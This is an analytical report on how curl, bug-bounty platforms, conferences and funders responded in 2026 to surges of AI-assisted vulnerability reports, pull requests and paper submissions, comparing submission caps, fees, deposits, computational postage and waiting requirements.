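Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. By then, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. He hoped that without the money, people would stop sending invented flaws and the best researchers would keep reporting real ones. He decided against charging people to submit reports, and he moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub to make the change obvious.

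Reports fell sharply in February. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg did not claim success, since the senders might not have found the new address yet. GitHub's reporting system also suited the team poorly, because they could not publish invalid reports, label them as slop or discuss a report without the sender seeing. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

### curl's valid reports, 2026

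The reports also came back, but they were much better. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). More of the rest described real bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and different people often sent detailed reports of the same flaw.

The better reports were a greater burden. By May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost all his working days verifying their claims, judging their severity, writing patches, finding out when each bug had entered the code and writing advisories. His wife said for the first time that she was worried about his hours. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he noted that higher-quality reports take more time.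 A team can drop a bad report once someone finds the mistake, but it has to take a good one through every step.

No filter could have removed this work, so the team temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the pause would run from 1 July to 3 August. Paying support customers would still get full service, and ordinary issues and pull requests stayed open. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to features they had neglected. No emergency arose that he knew of, and no worried company bought a support contract.

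He had expected a rush of saved-up reports in August, but in his weekly letter of 14 August 2026 he described the rate as still rather low, with one report that was plainly slop. The closure seems to have given the team a real rest with few visible drawbacks. It is harder to know whether it harmed users, because an attacker who found a flaw in July had no reason to announce it. Timing also helped. On 15 September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. If she had found it in early July, she would have had to wait a month to report it to curl.

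The team moved up its next release because of that flaw and fixed 22 vulnerabilities on 14 October, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The flaw was the only one of the 22 that the team rated HIGH, the second-highest of its four severity levels, and the first HIGH flaw it had published since October 2023.

The team still had a queue of reports after clearing 22 flaws. About ten new reports a day arrived over one October weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. The team decided that from 26 October people should report flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity publicly, as ordinary GitHub issues, and keep only more serious ones private. Security teams normally keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, so that attackers don't learn of it first.

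In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admitted that the change would not reduce the work per report and would give attackers a little longer to exploit minor flaws. But it would let outsiders help assess reports and write and check fixes. He noted that whenever curl published a fix, many researchers used AI tools to search it for related mistakes, and he preferred them to do that before the release. Over 90% of past reports concerned flaws rated below HIGH, so the policy covers most of the work. It adds reviewers instead of filtering reports, which is the right kind of remedy for valid reports as long as enough competent people take part.

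The team had also considered ignoring all flaws rated LOW. It decided against this because the public catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process through which someone else could list a flaw that curl had declined to list. It chose instead to raise the standard for calling something a vulnerability.

Many people told Stenberg to ignore the slop. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that slop reports had practically disappeared since spring and that the current problem was "high volume, high quality".

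The largest single batch came on 5 November, when the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked to join OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open source projects for flaws. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the team judged five of the claims to be vulnerabilities, all of LOW severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that the suggested patch would have created the vulnerability the report described.

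| curl reports | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before the OSS Scanner batch | about 16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| OSS Scanner batch, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row is approximate because it combines a vulnerability rate from April with a bug rate that Stenberg gave in November, and its last column presumably includes duplicates. In the OSS Scanner batch, 91% of the reports described something wrong with the code, compared with about 35% from 2019 to 2024, even though the batch had a lower valid rate. The team's stricter standard moved some findings from the first column into the second.

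Some of this correct work was not worth having. Most of the faults were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. The batch included ways to reproduce each fault and often a suggested patch, but a person still usually had to work through a long report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks later, eleven of the faults were still unresolved. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. A project that receives enough valid reports also has to decide which real faults to leave unfixed.

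By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 that the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

In his slides of 6 October, Stenberg said that curl had not seen a similar flood of pull requests. Less than three weeks later, he wrote in his weekly letter that pull requests made with AI had risen steeply over the past month. Their quality was uneven, he said, and some submitters apparently did not understand their own changes. The same maintainers now had a surplus of sound vulnerability reports and a growing number of doubtful pull requests.

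### Did ending the bounty work?

Stenberg ended the rewards to get rid of worthless reports, and by spring they had almost disappeared. His decision may not be the reason, because AI tools improved over the same weeks. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, writes that HackerOne dates a surge in reports across its platform to February 2026, when more capable models came out. A person who asked a 2025 model to find a flaw in curl often got an invented one, but by spring the same low-effort request could produce a real bug and a working demonstration of it.

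The sequence of events rules out some explanations. The move to GitHub may have caused the quiet February, but it can't explain why slop didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne in March. The end of the bounty can't explain why reports doubled, since removing a reward should, if anything, reduce them. Better tools are the most plausible cause of the growth in sound reports. They had already begun to help before the bounty ended. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a news round-up, Stenberg already knew by then of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.

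The disappearance of slop is harder to explain. Better tools would turn some bad reports into good ones, and the loss of the reward would discourage people who had been guessing for money. curl's figures aren't enough to separate the two effects, because both began at about the same time and there is no control case in which curl kept its bounty. The best available comparison is with other projects and platforms, many of which kept paying.

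### Other projects and bounty platforms

The rise in curl's reports during 2025 was unusual. HackerOne compared curl with other open source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node.js and Rails, and found that curl's reports had risen sharply over four quarters while theirs stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, but the other projects paid too, and he left the question open. Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a browser, later received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explained that many were low-quality and that its security team could not keep up.

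In April 2026, Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others were now seeing more and better reports. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, Django, git and the Linux kernel, said yes. Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and people with the same experience were the most likely to answer. But it is very unlikely that all 27 projects changed their rewards that winter, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that better tools improved reports whether or not a project had dropped its bounty.

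HackerOne itself describes a similar pattern. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in spring 2026 that reports had risen 76% in a year while the share of valid ones had held steady, according to McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. In November, Lee, the company's vice-president of operations, said third-quarter volume was up 130% on a year before and quality was improving. By then HackerOne required people to verify their identity before reporting to a paying programme, and its software was closing clearly bad reports, so these controls may explain some of the improvement.

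The annual totals, however, suggest that valid reports grew more slowly than reports overall. HackerOne (2026), in its yearly research report, counted 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* gave 84,900 for the previous twelve months, so valid reports grew by about 9%. Suppose that the number of all reports was 76% above the previous year's level from February to June and equal to it before that. The total for the year would then have risen by about 32%. That would mean either that the valid share fell or that many of the spring's reports were still awaiting a verdict. Duplicates may explain part of the gap, since Lee noted that many researchers were running similar tools on the same open source code.

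By contrast, submissions to Bugcrowd, a rival platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Reports to curl improved that same month. This fits the idea that rewards attract junk, because Bugcrowd's clients pay and curl had stopped. But HackerOne's clients pay too, so rewards can't be the full explanation. Bugcrowd and HackerOne both sell services that sort reports, and neither has published data that would let an outsider check its description.

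Volume grew in all of them. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reported a 453% rise in submissions to its programme since October 2025. The share of reports whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%. Wordfence, which secures WordPress websites, pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they had no financial reason to misreport their use of it.

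There is also evidence that companies receive valid reports faster than they can act on them. HackerOne found that the number of valid reports still open on its platform rose 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. These figures seem to conflict. In a steady queue, the number of open reports equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If that time had halved, arrivals would have had to grow about fivefold to produce such a backlog, but valid reports grew by only about 16% in two years. The most likely explanation is that the average covers only resolved reports and leaves out old ones that are still open. In the same report, 70% of 111 security leaders said that confirmed flaws were reaching them faster than their teams could fix them. HackerOne sells help with fixing flaws, so it has an interest in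 that finding.

Two programmes paused that spring for opposite reasons. Nextcloud, which makes file storage and sharing software, stopped its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports", as Computing reported, and hoped to restart it once it had better filters. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies had supported since 2012 and that had paid for curl's rewards, also stopped taking submissions. HackerOne explained, in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the ability to fix them. The fund had been spending 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. To reopen, it would need to pay for more fixing.

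## Rate limits: capping how much one party may submit

When Nextcloud and the Internet Bug Bounty paused, they turned everyone away, including people with a single good report to send. A rate limit is usually milder because everyone can still submit something, up to a cap.

### Three kinds of cap

Most rate limits cap the number of submissions in a given period. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists several. The database conference VLDB lets an author submit at most twelve papers a year and two in a month. One computer science programme at the US National Science Foundation lets a researcher take part in at most two proposals in any twelve months.

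A project can instead cap how many submissions one party has open at once. The project behind Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in open source projects.

An institution can also cap its total intake. When TMLR launched, it had over 150 editors and 1,500 reviewers, and worked out that they could handle 150 papers a month. It announced that it would temporarily stop taking submissions if it received more than that. curl's closure in July 2026 stopped intake entirely.

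A cap on submissions per period works the same way however busy reviewers are, but the effect of a cap on open submissions depends on how fast they respond. Under a cap of three open pull requests, someone whose pull requests a maintainer closes within six hours can open twelve a day, while a careful contributor whose three changes wait a month for review can submit nothing else that month. The cap is therefore loosest for people whose work maintainers dismiss fastest. However, it tightens automatically when maintainers fall behind, and it prevents any one person from filling the queue alone.

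Only an intake cap limits the reviewers' total load. If party i would send xᵢ submissions, a cap of k per party leaves

Σ min(xᵢ, k)

The effect of a per-person cap depends mainly on how concentrated the submissions are. If a project receives 100 pull requests and allows two per person, the cap leaves ten if five people sent twenty each, but all 100 if a hundred people sent one each. A cap on total intake avoids this problem but needs a way to decide who gets the places, and first come, first served favours people whose agents can submit within a minute of opening.

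### Choosing the best work first

GitHub argues that a cap also improves the quality of submissions, because a contributor who can submit only a few changes has to decide which ones most deserve review before a maintainer sees any of them.

A cap raises the share of good submissions when contributors can judge their own work. If a contributor has ten drafts, two of them good, and faces a cap of two, she will submit the good ones if she can identify them. If she can't, she picks two at random, and on average 0.4 of them are good. The maintainer has 80% less to read either way, but with random picks the share of good submissions stays at 20% on average, and the project loses an average of 1.6 good changes.

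Shah cites a 2023 ICML experiment on self-assessment as some evidence that authors can choose well between their own papers, though he also cites a study in which co-authors disagreed about the merits of their joint work. It is doubtful that this ability extends to people who submit work they don't understand. Someone who can't explain a paper, like most of the authors whom TMLR questioned, is unlikely to know whether it is better than their other papers.

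If all ten drafts are good, a cap keeps out good work no matter how well the contributor chooses. A cap on open submissions delays that work rather than refusing it. Limited to five a week, the 45 findings that curl received in one email in November would have taken nine weeks to arrive. The team would have had the same amount of work but could have planned for it. However, any serious flaw near the end of the list would have stayed unreported for two months.

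### Ten accounts

A cap also assumes that one person can't easily pose as several. Suppose the security team, which has 20 hours a week and spends two hours reviewing each report, limits each account to one report a week. Five researchers send one each. A sixth person, whose agent has drafted ten, could submit them all by opening ten accounts.

With one account, he can send one report. Six reports arrive in total, and by the simple queue formula an answer takes a quarter of a week on average. If he registers ten accounts, he can send all ten of his reports. The team then receives fifteen, which take 30 hours, and its backlog grows by five reports a week. The cap now limits only the researchers who follow it, who can still send just one report each.

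Security researchers call this use of false identities a Sybil attack. A cap resists it only if another identity is more trouble to get than another submission is worth. A GitHub account is quick to create. ICLR requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, where moderators can take up to two weeks to approve a newcomer without an institutional email address. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, using duplicate accounts can lead to a lifetime ban.

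### GitHub's limit on open pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests a user may have open in a project at one time. The limit applies to users without write access, which is permission to change the project's code directly. A user who reaches the limit can't open another pull request until one of theirs is merged or closed, but they can close one themselves.

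Pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards its user's limit, so running more agents does not raise the limit. Maintainers can put trusted contributors on a bypass list, which exempts them without giving them write access. Draft pull requests, which authors mark as unfinished, do not count. This lets people work in the open, but someone at the limit can still open any number of drafts, which take up maintainers' time if they look at them.

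GitHub already had stricter controls. Maintainers could temporarily limit who may interact with a project. They could also restrict pull requests to collaborators, which still lets outsiders read and comment on them, or turn pull requests off, which GitHub notes also hides the existing ones. PocketBase, a tool for building the server side of an app, restricted pull requests to collaborators and blamed "recent LLM spam". The new limit suits projects that still want outside help.

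In August, GitHub let organisations set the limit for all their projects in one place (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*). But a person whose agent opens one pull request in each of 500 unrelated projects never reaches any of their limits. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring controls that would work across projects. Some projects already look for this pattern themselves. Raskin and colleagues found that the transformers project has a bot that flags new accounts and accounts that have copied unusually many projects within a day.

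GitHub's evidence that the limit works is praise from three maintainers it chose and quoted on its own blog. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said that it had "helped us want to review pull requests again", but described the effect on the backlog only as something he expected. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and Linux computers, described enthusiastic users who each sent many nearly identical pull requests, a concentrated load that a cap handles well. Vincent Koc of OpenClaw welcomed the feature without describing any result. Their relief is probably real, but none of them gave figures for the limit's effect.

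Data from Raskin and colleagues give some idea of how much slop a rate limit could stop. Their 1,786 labelled pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom sent only one, but one person sent 52. Even a rule allowing each person a single labelled pull request across all 76 affected projects would have stopped only 712 of them, or 40%.

A limit within one project could do less. At click, 256 people sent the 291 labelled pull requests, so a limit of one per person would have stopped 35, or 12%. At transformers, 298 people sent 454, and the same limit would have stopped 34%. GitHub's limit is looser because a person can open another pull request whenever one closes. But it counts all open pull requests, not just labelled ones, so it may stop more than these figures suggest where a few people send many.

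The monthly number of labelled pull requests barely changed between May and July, although the limit launched in June. This is weak evidence against the limit, because Raskin and colleagues didn't record which projects had turned it on.

### ICLR's limits on authors

ICLR 2027 introduced two caps. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer needs at least one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals. A newcomer can therefore submit one paper alone or with other newcomers, and further papers only with qualified co-authors.

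ICLR planned to flag authors who were over a quota when they submitted their abstracts. If any were still over it when full papers were due, the conference would desk-reject their papers at random until everyone complied. The two deadlines were 18 and 25 September 2026, which gave authors a week to drop their weakest papers. Random rejection ignores which papers the authors think are best, so it gives them a good reason to choose for themselves.

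The one-paper rule is based on data from ICLR 2026, where about 20% of submissions, or roughly 3,900 papers, had no author on the programme committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. Based on the conference's overall totals, that works out to around 460 acceptances, or 12% of the 3,900, compared with about 31% of other papers. If ICLR had excluded the whole group, it would have lost several hundred papers that its own reviewers had judged good enough.

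The data do not match the rule exactly, because the chairs counted papers with no author on the final committee, whereas the rule covers papers with no author *qualified* to review. The count presumably includes some papers by experienced researchers who were qualified but did not review in 2026.

The cap would have removed fairly few submissions that year. About 40% of the papers in this group, or about 8% of all submissions, came from authors who submitted several such papers. Each author could still have submitted one, so the cap would have removed less than that 8%, and perhaps about 4% if most of these authors had two papers each.

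The 20-paper limit affects even fewer people, as under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The chairs wrote that they found it difficult to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. The limit was also meant to stop people from escaping the one-paper rule on a large scale by adding an experienced co-author. The chairs avoided a lower limit at short notice because junior researchers often can't control how many papers the head of their group expects to join.

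The chairs' main objection to their own policy is this exemption. Qualified researchers could now sell their names, because adding one to a newcomers' paper exempts it from the one-paper quota. The chairs call this "gift authorship" and asked people to report it. Two safeguards limit the practice, though neither would catch someone who does it only twice. The 20-paper limit prevents any researcher from lending their name to more than 20 papers. ICLR also publishes authors' names after the decisions, even for rejected papers, so there is a public record if a researcher suddenly appears beside many unrelated newcomers.

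The chairs acknowledged strong feelings about the policy on both sides and accepted that it would disadvantage some good researchers. Their examples were established researchers from other fields who have never published at a listed venue, and junior researchers with several good papers to resubmit after careless reviews elsewhere. The rule makes these junior researchers wait because of reviewers' mistakes, even though they have done nothing to overload the system.

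A student can also lose a paper because a co-author exceeded the limit. If a professor has 25 papers and ICLR removes five at random, a student whose only paper is one of the 25 has a one in five chance of losing it. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proves that no procedure for enforcing such limits can always avoid punishing co-authors unfairly. Letting the professor choose which papers to drop would avoid random removal, but the student would then depend on the professor's priorities.

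### Submissions after the caps

Submissions to ICLR 2027 apparently tripled despite the caps. Along with his figure of 60,000, Hiemstra shared a screenshot of a post by Denny Zhou, an AI researcher, who wrote that the total exceeded all previous years combined. Neither count is official, and both may include papers that the organisers later removed. The number might have been higher without the caps, but a rule that would have removed less than 8% of the 2026 papers could not offset a tripling, especially if many of the additional papers came from people who submitted only one.

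Complaints about the quality of reviewing followed in November. *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, collected several. One reviewer asked the authors to explain "standard deviation", and another left a chatbot's opening line at the top of a review. People share the worst examples, so these can't show that reviewing was worse than the year before. A fairer test will be possible after ICLR announces its decisions, expected on 16 December, because the chairs have promised to share data on how the policy worked.

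The computer vision conference CVPR adopted the same one-paper rule for 2027 before the results were available. It also kept its existing limit of 25 papers per author.

In one small case, workshop proposals to NeurIPS (2026) increased even though almost everyone followed the caps. NeurIPS barred anyone from organising more than two proposals and limited each proposal to eight organisers, which restricts padding of the organiser list. Organisers broke these rules in only five cases. NeurIPS received 477 proposals for 102 places and described this number of proposals as a significant increase on the previous year.

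### Dividing a quota among co-authors

Under a fixed limit, a paper counts as one full submission against each author's allowance. Shah considers this unfair to collaborators, because thirty people who write one paper together ask for only one set of reviews. The limit could instead count a paper with n authors as 1/n of a submission for each of them, but this would reward padding the author list. Someone with an allowance of two could add nine names to every paper and submit twenty.

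Shah looks for a charge f(a) that favours real collaboration without rewarding padding. He starts from a model of how people divide credit for a paper, in which the lead author of a paper with a authors receives 1/Hₐ of the credit, where

Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a

A lead author with a budget of k can submit k/f(a) papers of this size and earns k/(f(a)Hₐ) in credit. Writing alone, at a charge of one per paper, the same person earns k. Padding therefore brings no extra credit as long as f(a) is at least 1/Hₐ. Shah's harmonic rule also charges every author a fixed amount, however long the list of names:

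f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞)/Hₐ

Here N₁ is the number of papers a person may submit alone, which is also their starting budget, and N∞ is the maximum they may submit however many co-authors they have. If N₁ is 2 and N∞ is 20, a paper with five authors deducts about 0.49 from each author's budget, so someone who always writes with four others can submit four papers.

In June 2026, TMLR announced annual quotas that follow a more generous version of this rule. An author may submit two single-author papers a year, or nine papers if each has nine authors. Reviewers and editors get twice the quota, and desk-rejected papers still count toward it.

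Shah's guarantee against padding does not hold at these settings. In his credit model, a lead author who replaces two solo papers with nine padded ones raises their total credit from 2 to about 3.2. The lead author would need eight people willing to use up their own budgets. That is an obstacle for someone working alone, but a smaller one for a group that agrees to share credit.

### Grant applications

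The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a cap aimed at a few very prolific applicants. NIH (2025) announced that, from 25 September 2025, it would accept at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. An application with several leaders counts towards each leader's limit. The limit covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* explains that NIH assigns an application to a year by its council round, the review cycle that considers it, so researchers can't simply count from January.

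NIH had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. A limit of six removes at least 34 of them. False identities are harder to use at NIH than on GitHub, since investigators usually apply through a university or other institution. A research group could still get around the limit by naming a different member as leader on each application, much as newcomers at ICLR could add an experienced author.

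NIH says few investigators had been submitting more than six applications a year. The cap should therefore stop extreme cases without reducing the total much. NIH does not appear to have published figures on the number or quality of applications since the cap took effect, so it is unclear how much reviewing time the cap has saved.

The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU, had a more widespread problem. Each of its panels faced over 250 proposals in 2026, up from between 50 and 150. The council announced tighter restrictions on reapplying after a rejection, which affect many more people than a cap aimed at prolific applicants. Shah notes that the council partly reversed these restrictions after researchers objected.

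## Fees, deposits and payment in reviewing work

A cap on submissions per person does little when thousands of people send one each. A fee, deposit or reviewing requirement can still affect them, because it can apply to a person's first submission as well as the twentieth.

A venue can charge submitters a fee or hold a deposit. It can also make them use computing power or wait before submitting, or ask them to review other people's work in return. Another option is to reduce the reward for a successful submission, as curl did when it ended its bounty.

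### When a submission is worth sending

Suppose a bug bounty pays V for a valid report, and preparing one costs the sender c. The sender also puts down a deposit D, which the programme returns if the report is valid and keeps if it is not. With a chance of success p, the sender wins V with probability p, loses D with probability 1 − p, and spends c either way. The average gain is

pV − c − (1 − p)D

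Sending the report pays when this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + D) ≥ c + D, so the sender needs

p ≥ (c + D)/(V + D)

When an AI agent can write a report for $1 and the bounty is $500, the report is financially worth submitting without a deposit if its chance of success is at least 0.2%, or one in 500. A $50 deposit, forfeited if the report fails, raises that threshold to 51/550, or about 9.3%.

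A fee F changes the threshold to (c + F)/V, which is 10.2% for a fee of $50. A fee and a deposit are much the same to someone who is guessing, but very different to an expert who spends $400 worth of time on a report and succeeds nine times in ten. The last row below assumes that the programme stops paying and that public credit for a finding is worth $10.

| Rule | Chance of success a $1 guess needs | Expert's average gain |
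|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0.2% | $50 |
| $50 deposit | 9.3% | $45 |
| $50 fee | 10.2% | $0 |
| No reward, only credit worth $10 | 10% | −$391 |

The deposit costs the expert $5 on average, while the fee takes the whole gain. Without the reward, the expert needs another reason to do the work. Many people evidently have one, since reports to curl doubled in the months after it stopped paying rewards.

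A deposit has to grow with the reward. To keep out everyone whose chance is below p, it must be

D = (pV − c)/(1 − p)

Up to late 2024, curl's bug bounty paid an average of $1,220 per rewarded finding, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. At that average, a submitter who spends $1 on a report and loses a $50 deposit if it is invalid would break even with only a 4% chance of being right. About 5% of curl's reports were valid in mid-2025, so a typical report would still have been worth sending. Raising the break-even chance to 15%, the share of curl's reports that were valid in earlier years, would have taken a deposit of about $214.

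An affordable deposit does little to reduce a flood of valid reports, because their senders expect to get the money back. A fee would reduce valid reports as well as invalid ones, and it could help pay people to write fixes. But senders would weigh the fee against their own gain, which doesn't include what a fix is worth to everyone who uses the software. The fee would therefore also stop some reports that are worth far more than the money it raises.

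### Overconfidence, poverty and unreliable judges

Senders act on their own estimate of p, their chance of success. Stenberg thought that many people who sent curl bad reports believed they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them. Someone who puts the chance at 50% when it is really 2% will risk any deposit below $498 for a $500 reward. A hesitant beginner can make the opposite mistake: if she has found a real flaw but puts her chance at 8%, a $50 deposit will deter her from reporting it.

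Losing deposits may correct the first kind of mistake. A person who has lost $50 three times has learned something they might not have learned from a polite rejection. When an agent submits without its owner's attention, the owner learns this only after looking at the bill.

A deposit also deters poorer people more. Suppose losing a dollar hurts a student five times as much as winning one helps. The $50 deposit then works like a $250 one, and the student needs a 33% chance of success before reporting is worthwhile, while a richer person needs 9.3%. Someone who doesn't have $50, or can't send it abroad, can't report the flaw no matter how sure they are.

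The formula also assumes that reviewers judge correctly. Suppose they accept 80% of valid reports and 10% of worthless ones. Someone whose guesses are valid 2% of the time then gets 11% of them accepted, which is above the 9.3% threshold, so the deposit no longer deters guessing. The expert, whose reports are valid 90% of the time, gets only 73% accepted and loses about $49 per report. Of that loss, $35 comes from the reviewers' errors and would occur even without a deposit.

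Conferences would have this problem badly. Their decisions are so inconsistent, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, that a deposit that depended on acceptance would partly be a lottery. A conference could instead return the deposit on any paper that isn't plainly junk. If s is the chance of meeting that easier standard, the author's average gain becomes

pV − c − (1 − s)D

A careful author might have a 25% chance of acceptance but a 98% chance of a refund, so a $50 deposit would cost them $1 on average.

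A reviewer may also profit from rejecting submissions. A programme that pays its own rewards and keeps forfeited deposits gains $550 each time it wrongly rejects a valid $500 report, because it saves the reward and keeps a $50 deposit. The fear of driving away good researchers restrains it, but outsiders can't easily see how it decides. curl instead had an incentive to accept reports, because the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards and gave the project 20% of the money for each one. A programme can remove the temptation to reject valid reports by giving forfeited deposits to charity or by having an outside party hold the money and settle disputes.

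### Computational postage and attention bonds

Email users faced a flood of low-effort messages long before reviewers did. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer solve a moderately hard puzzle for every message. The puzzle would depend on the message, the recipient and the time, so nobody could reuse a solution. The recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly and discard any message without one. If each puzzle took ten seconds, an ordinary user would barely notice, but solving the puzzles for a million messages would take a single computer 116 days.

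In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton considered requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle for each email. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back spammers who stole processing time from other people's insecure computers. The two results were similar. Data from a large internet provider showed that, at that difficulty, a significant number of legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of mail.

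Postage of this kind raises c in the formula, but it is harder to set for submissions than for spam. A spammer earns a tiny amount per message, so a small cost can matter. A person hoping for a $500 bounty would have to spend about $46 on computing to face the same 9.3% threshold that a $50 deposit creates. Someone who already rents computing power for an agent could pay that as easily as a fee, but someone with an old laptop could not, and the reviewer would receive nothing from either.

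Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a scheme closer to a deposit in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006). Under their "attention bond", a recipient names a sum that any unknown sender must place with a third party. The recipient reads the message and then either takes the money or lets the sender have it back. This shifts the sorting to the sender, who already knows what the message contains. Loder and his co-authors argued that in some limited cases a bond does better than even a perfect filter, because a filter blocks every message the recipient doesn't want, including some that would benefit the sender more than they burden the recipient. A bond lets the sender compensate the recipient for reading those messages.

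The bond leaves the decision to the person who gains from keeping the money. In email this mostly corrects itself, because people who keep every bond stop hearing from strangers. The check is weaker at a leading conference, whose authors have few equally good places to go. (A regulator can't readily charge commenters at all, since the law obliges it to consider what they send.)

Compensation also works less well for reviewers than for ordinary email recipients. In 2025, a forfeited $50 deposit would have paid curl's security team between $4 and $33 an hour for the time a report took up, and most of the team's members were short of time.

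### Waiting in person

Hiroki Naito's 2026 proposal *Flow-by-Flow*, designed for patent offices, courts and journals, would require some submitters to wait at an office. The wait is meant to be a requirement that money and computing power can't easily meet. A submission of ordinary size from a verified person who hasn't used up an allowance would go straight into the queue. Anyone who wanted to send more, or something much bulkier, would first have to wait, showing an identity document at the start and end, and would then receive a passcode that worked for that submission only.

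The length of the wait depends on a score that software can compute by counting. For a patent application, the software would divide the number of claims, the number of pages and the number of cited references by the usual figures for the field, then multiply together any ratios above 1. An application with twice the usual figure on all three would score 8. With a base wait of two hours and no extra allowance for bulk, the applicant would wait sixteen hours, which could be split over several visits.

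Naito sets four conditions for any route past the cap:

- Nobody judges the content.
- The route uses no reviewer time.
- A verified person pays with their own time.
- Every submission pays separately.

Fees per claim or per page fail the third condition. Some submitters are orders of magnitude wealthier than others, so a fee that matters to a large company would shut out many people, whereas everyone has the same number of hours in a day.

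An applicant could still hire people to wait. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait would amount to a $60 fee, none of which would go to reviewers. Naito accepts this but argues that the number of people an applicant can find still limits the number of submissions. Sending 100,000 submissions would take at least 200,000 hours of waiting, about a year's work for 100 people.

Waiting would not deter valuable submissions. If a submission is worth $10,000 and the person waiting costs $30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 333 hours, or more than eight full working weeks, to deter it. If the score doubles the base wait, the base would have to exceed 166 hours.

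Naito does not recommend the scheme as it stands, because it would most burden people with disabilities and people in remote regions or poor countries, and because many legal systems guarantee prompt intake of applications. He presents it as proof that a scheme can meet all four conditions at once and invites others to find a less harsh version. For private platforms and journals, he suggests starting with per-person limits tied to a verified identity, the score, and an open cap on review time.

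According to the proposal, a fixed price only delays overload if demand keeps outgrowing reviewers' capacity. If the work sent to reviewers grows by 30% a year and their capacity stays the same, a charge that permanently halves the load delays overload by only about 2.6 years, and even one that cuts it by 95% delays overload by only 11.4 years. A venue that relies on a price would therefore have to keep raising it as demand grows.

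### A $100 fee at an AI conference

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) began charging for submissions to its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission to the main, survey and special tracks cost $100 unless it was a "primary" paper, meaning that none of its authors appeared on any other submission. The conference hoped the fee would encourage quality over quantity and promised to spend all the proceeds on its reviewers.

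Under the waiver, a second paper raises an author's total fee from nothing to $200, because neither paper then counts as primary. The rule also affects co-authors. If a professor submits five papers, each with a different student, the group owes $500, even if each student has written only one.

Someone who submits ten junk papers, each under a different name, pays nothing. IJCAI required every author to have an ORCID, a standard identifier for researchers, but anyone can register for one free. The fee therefore works more like a soft rate limit than a price on all submissions. Because it spares newcomers, as the organisers intended, it also doesn't affect someone who generates a single worthless paper.

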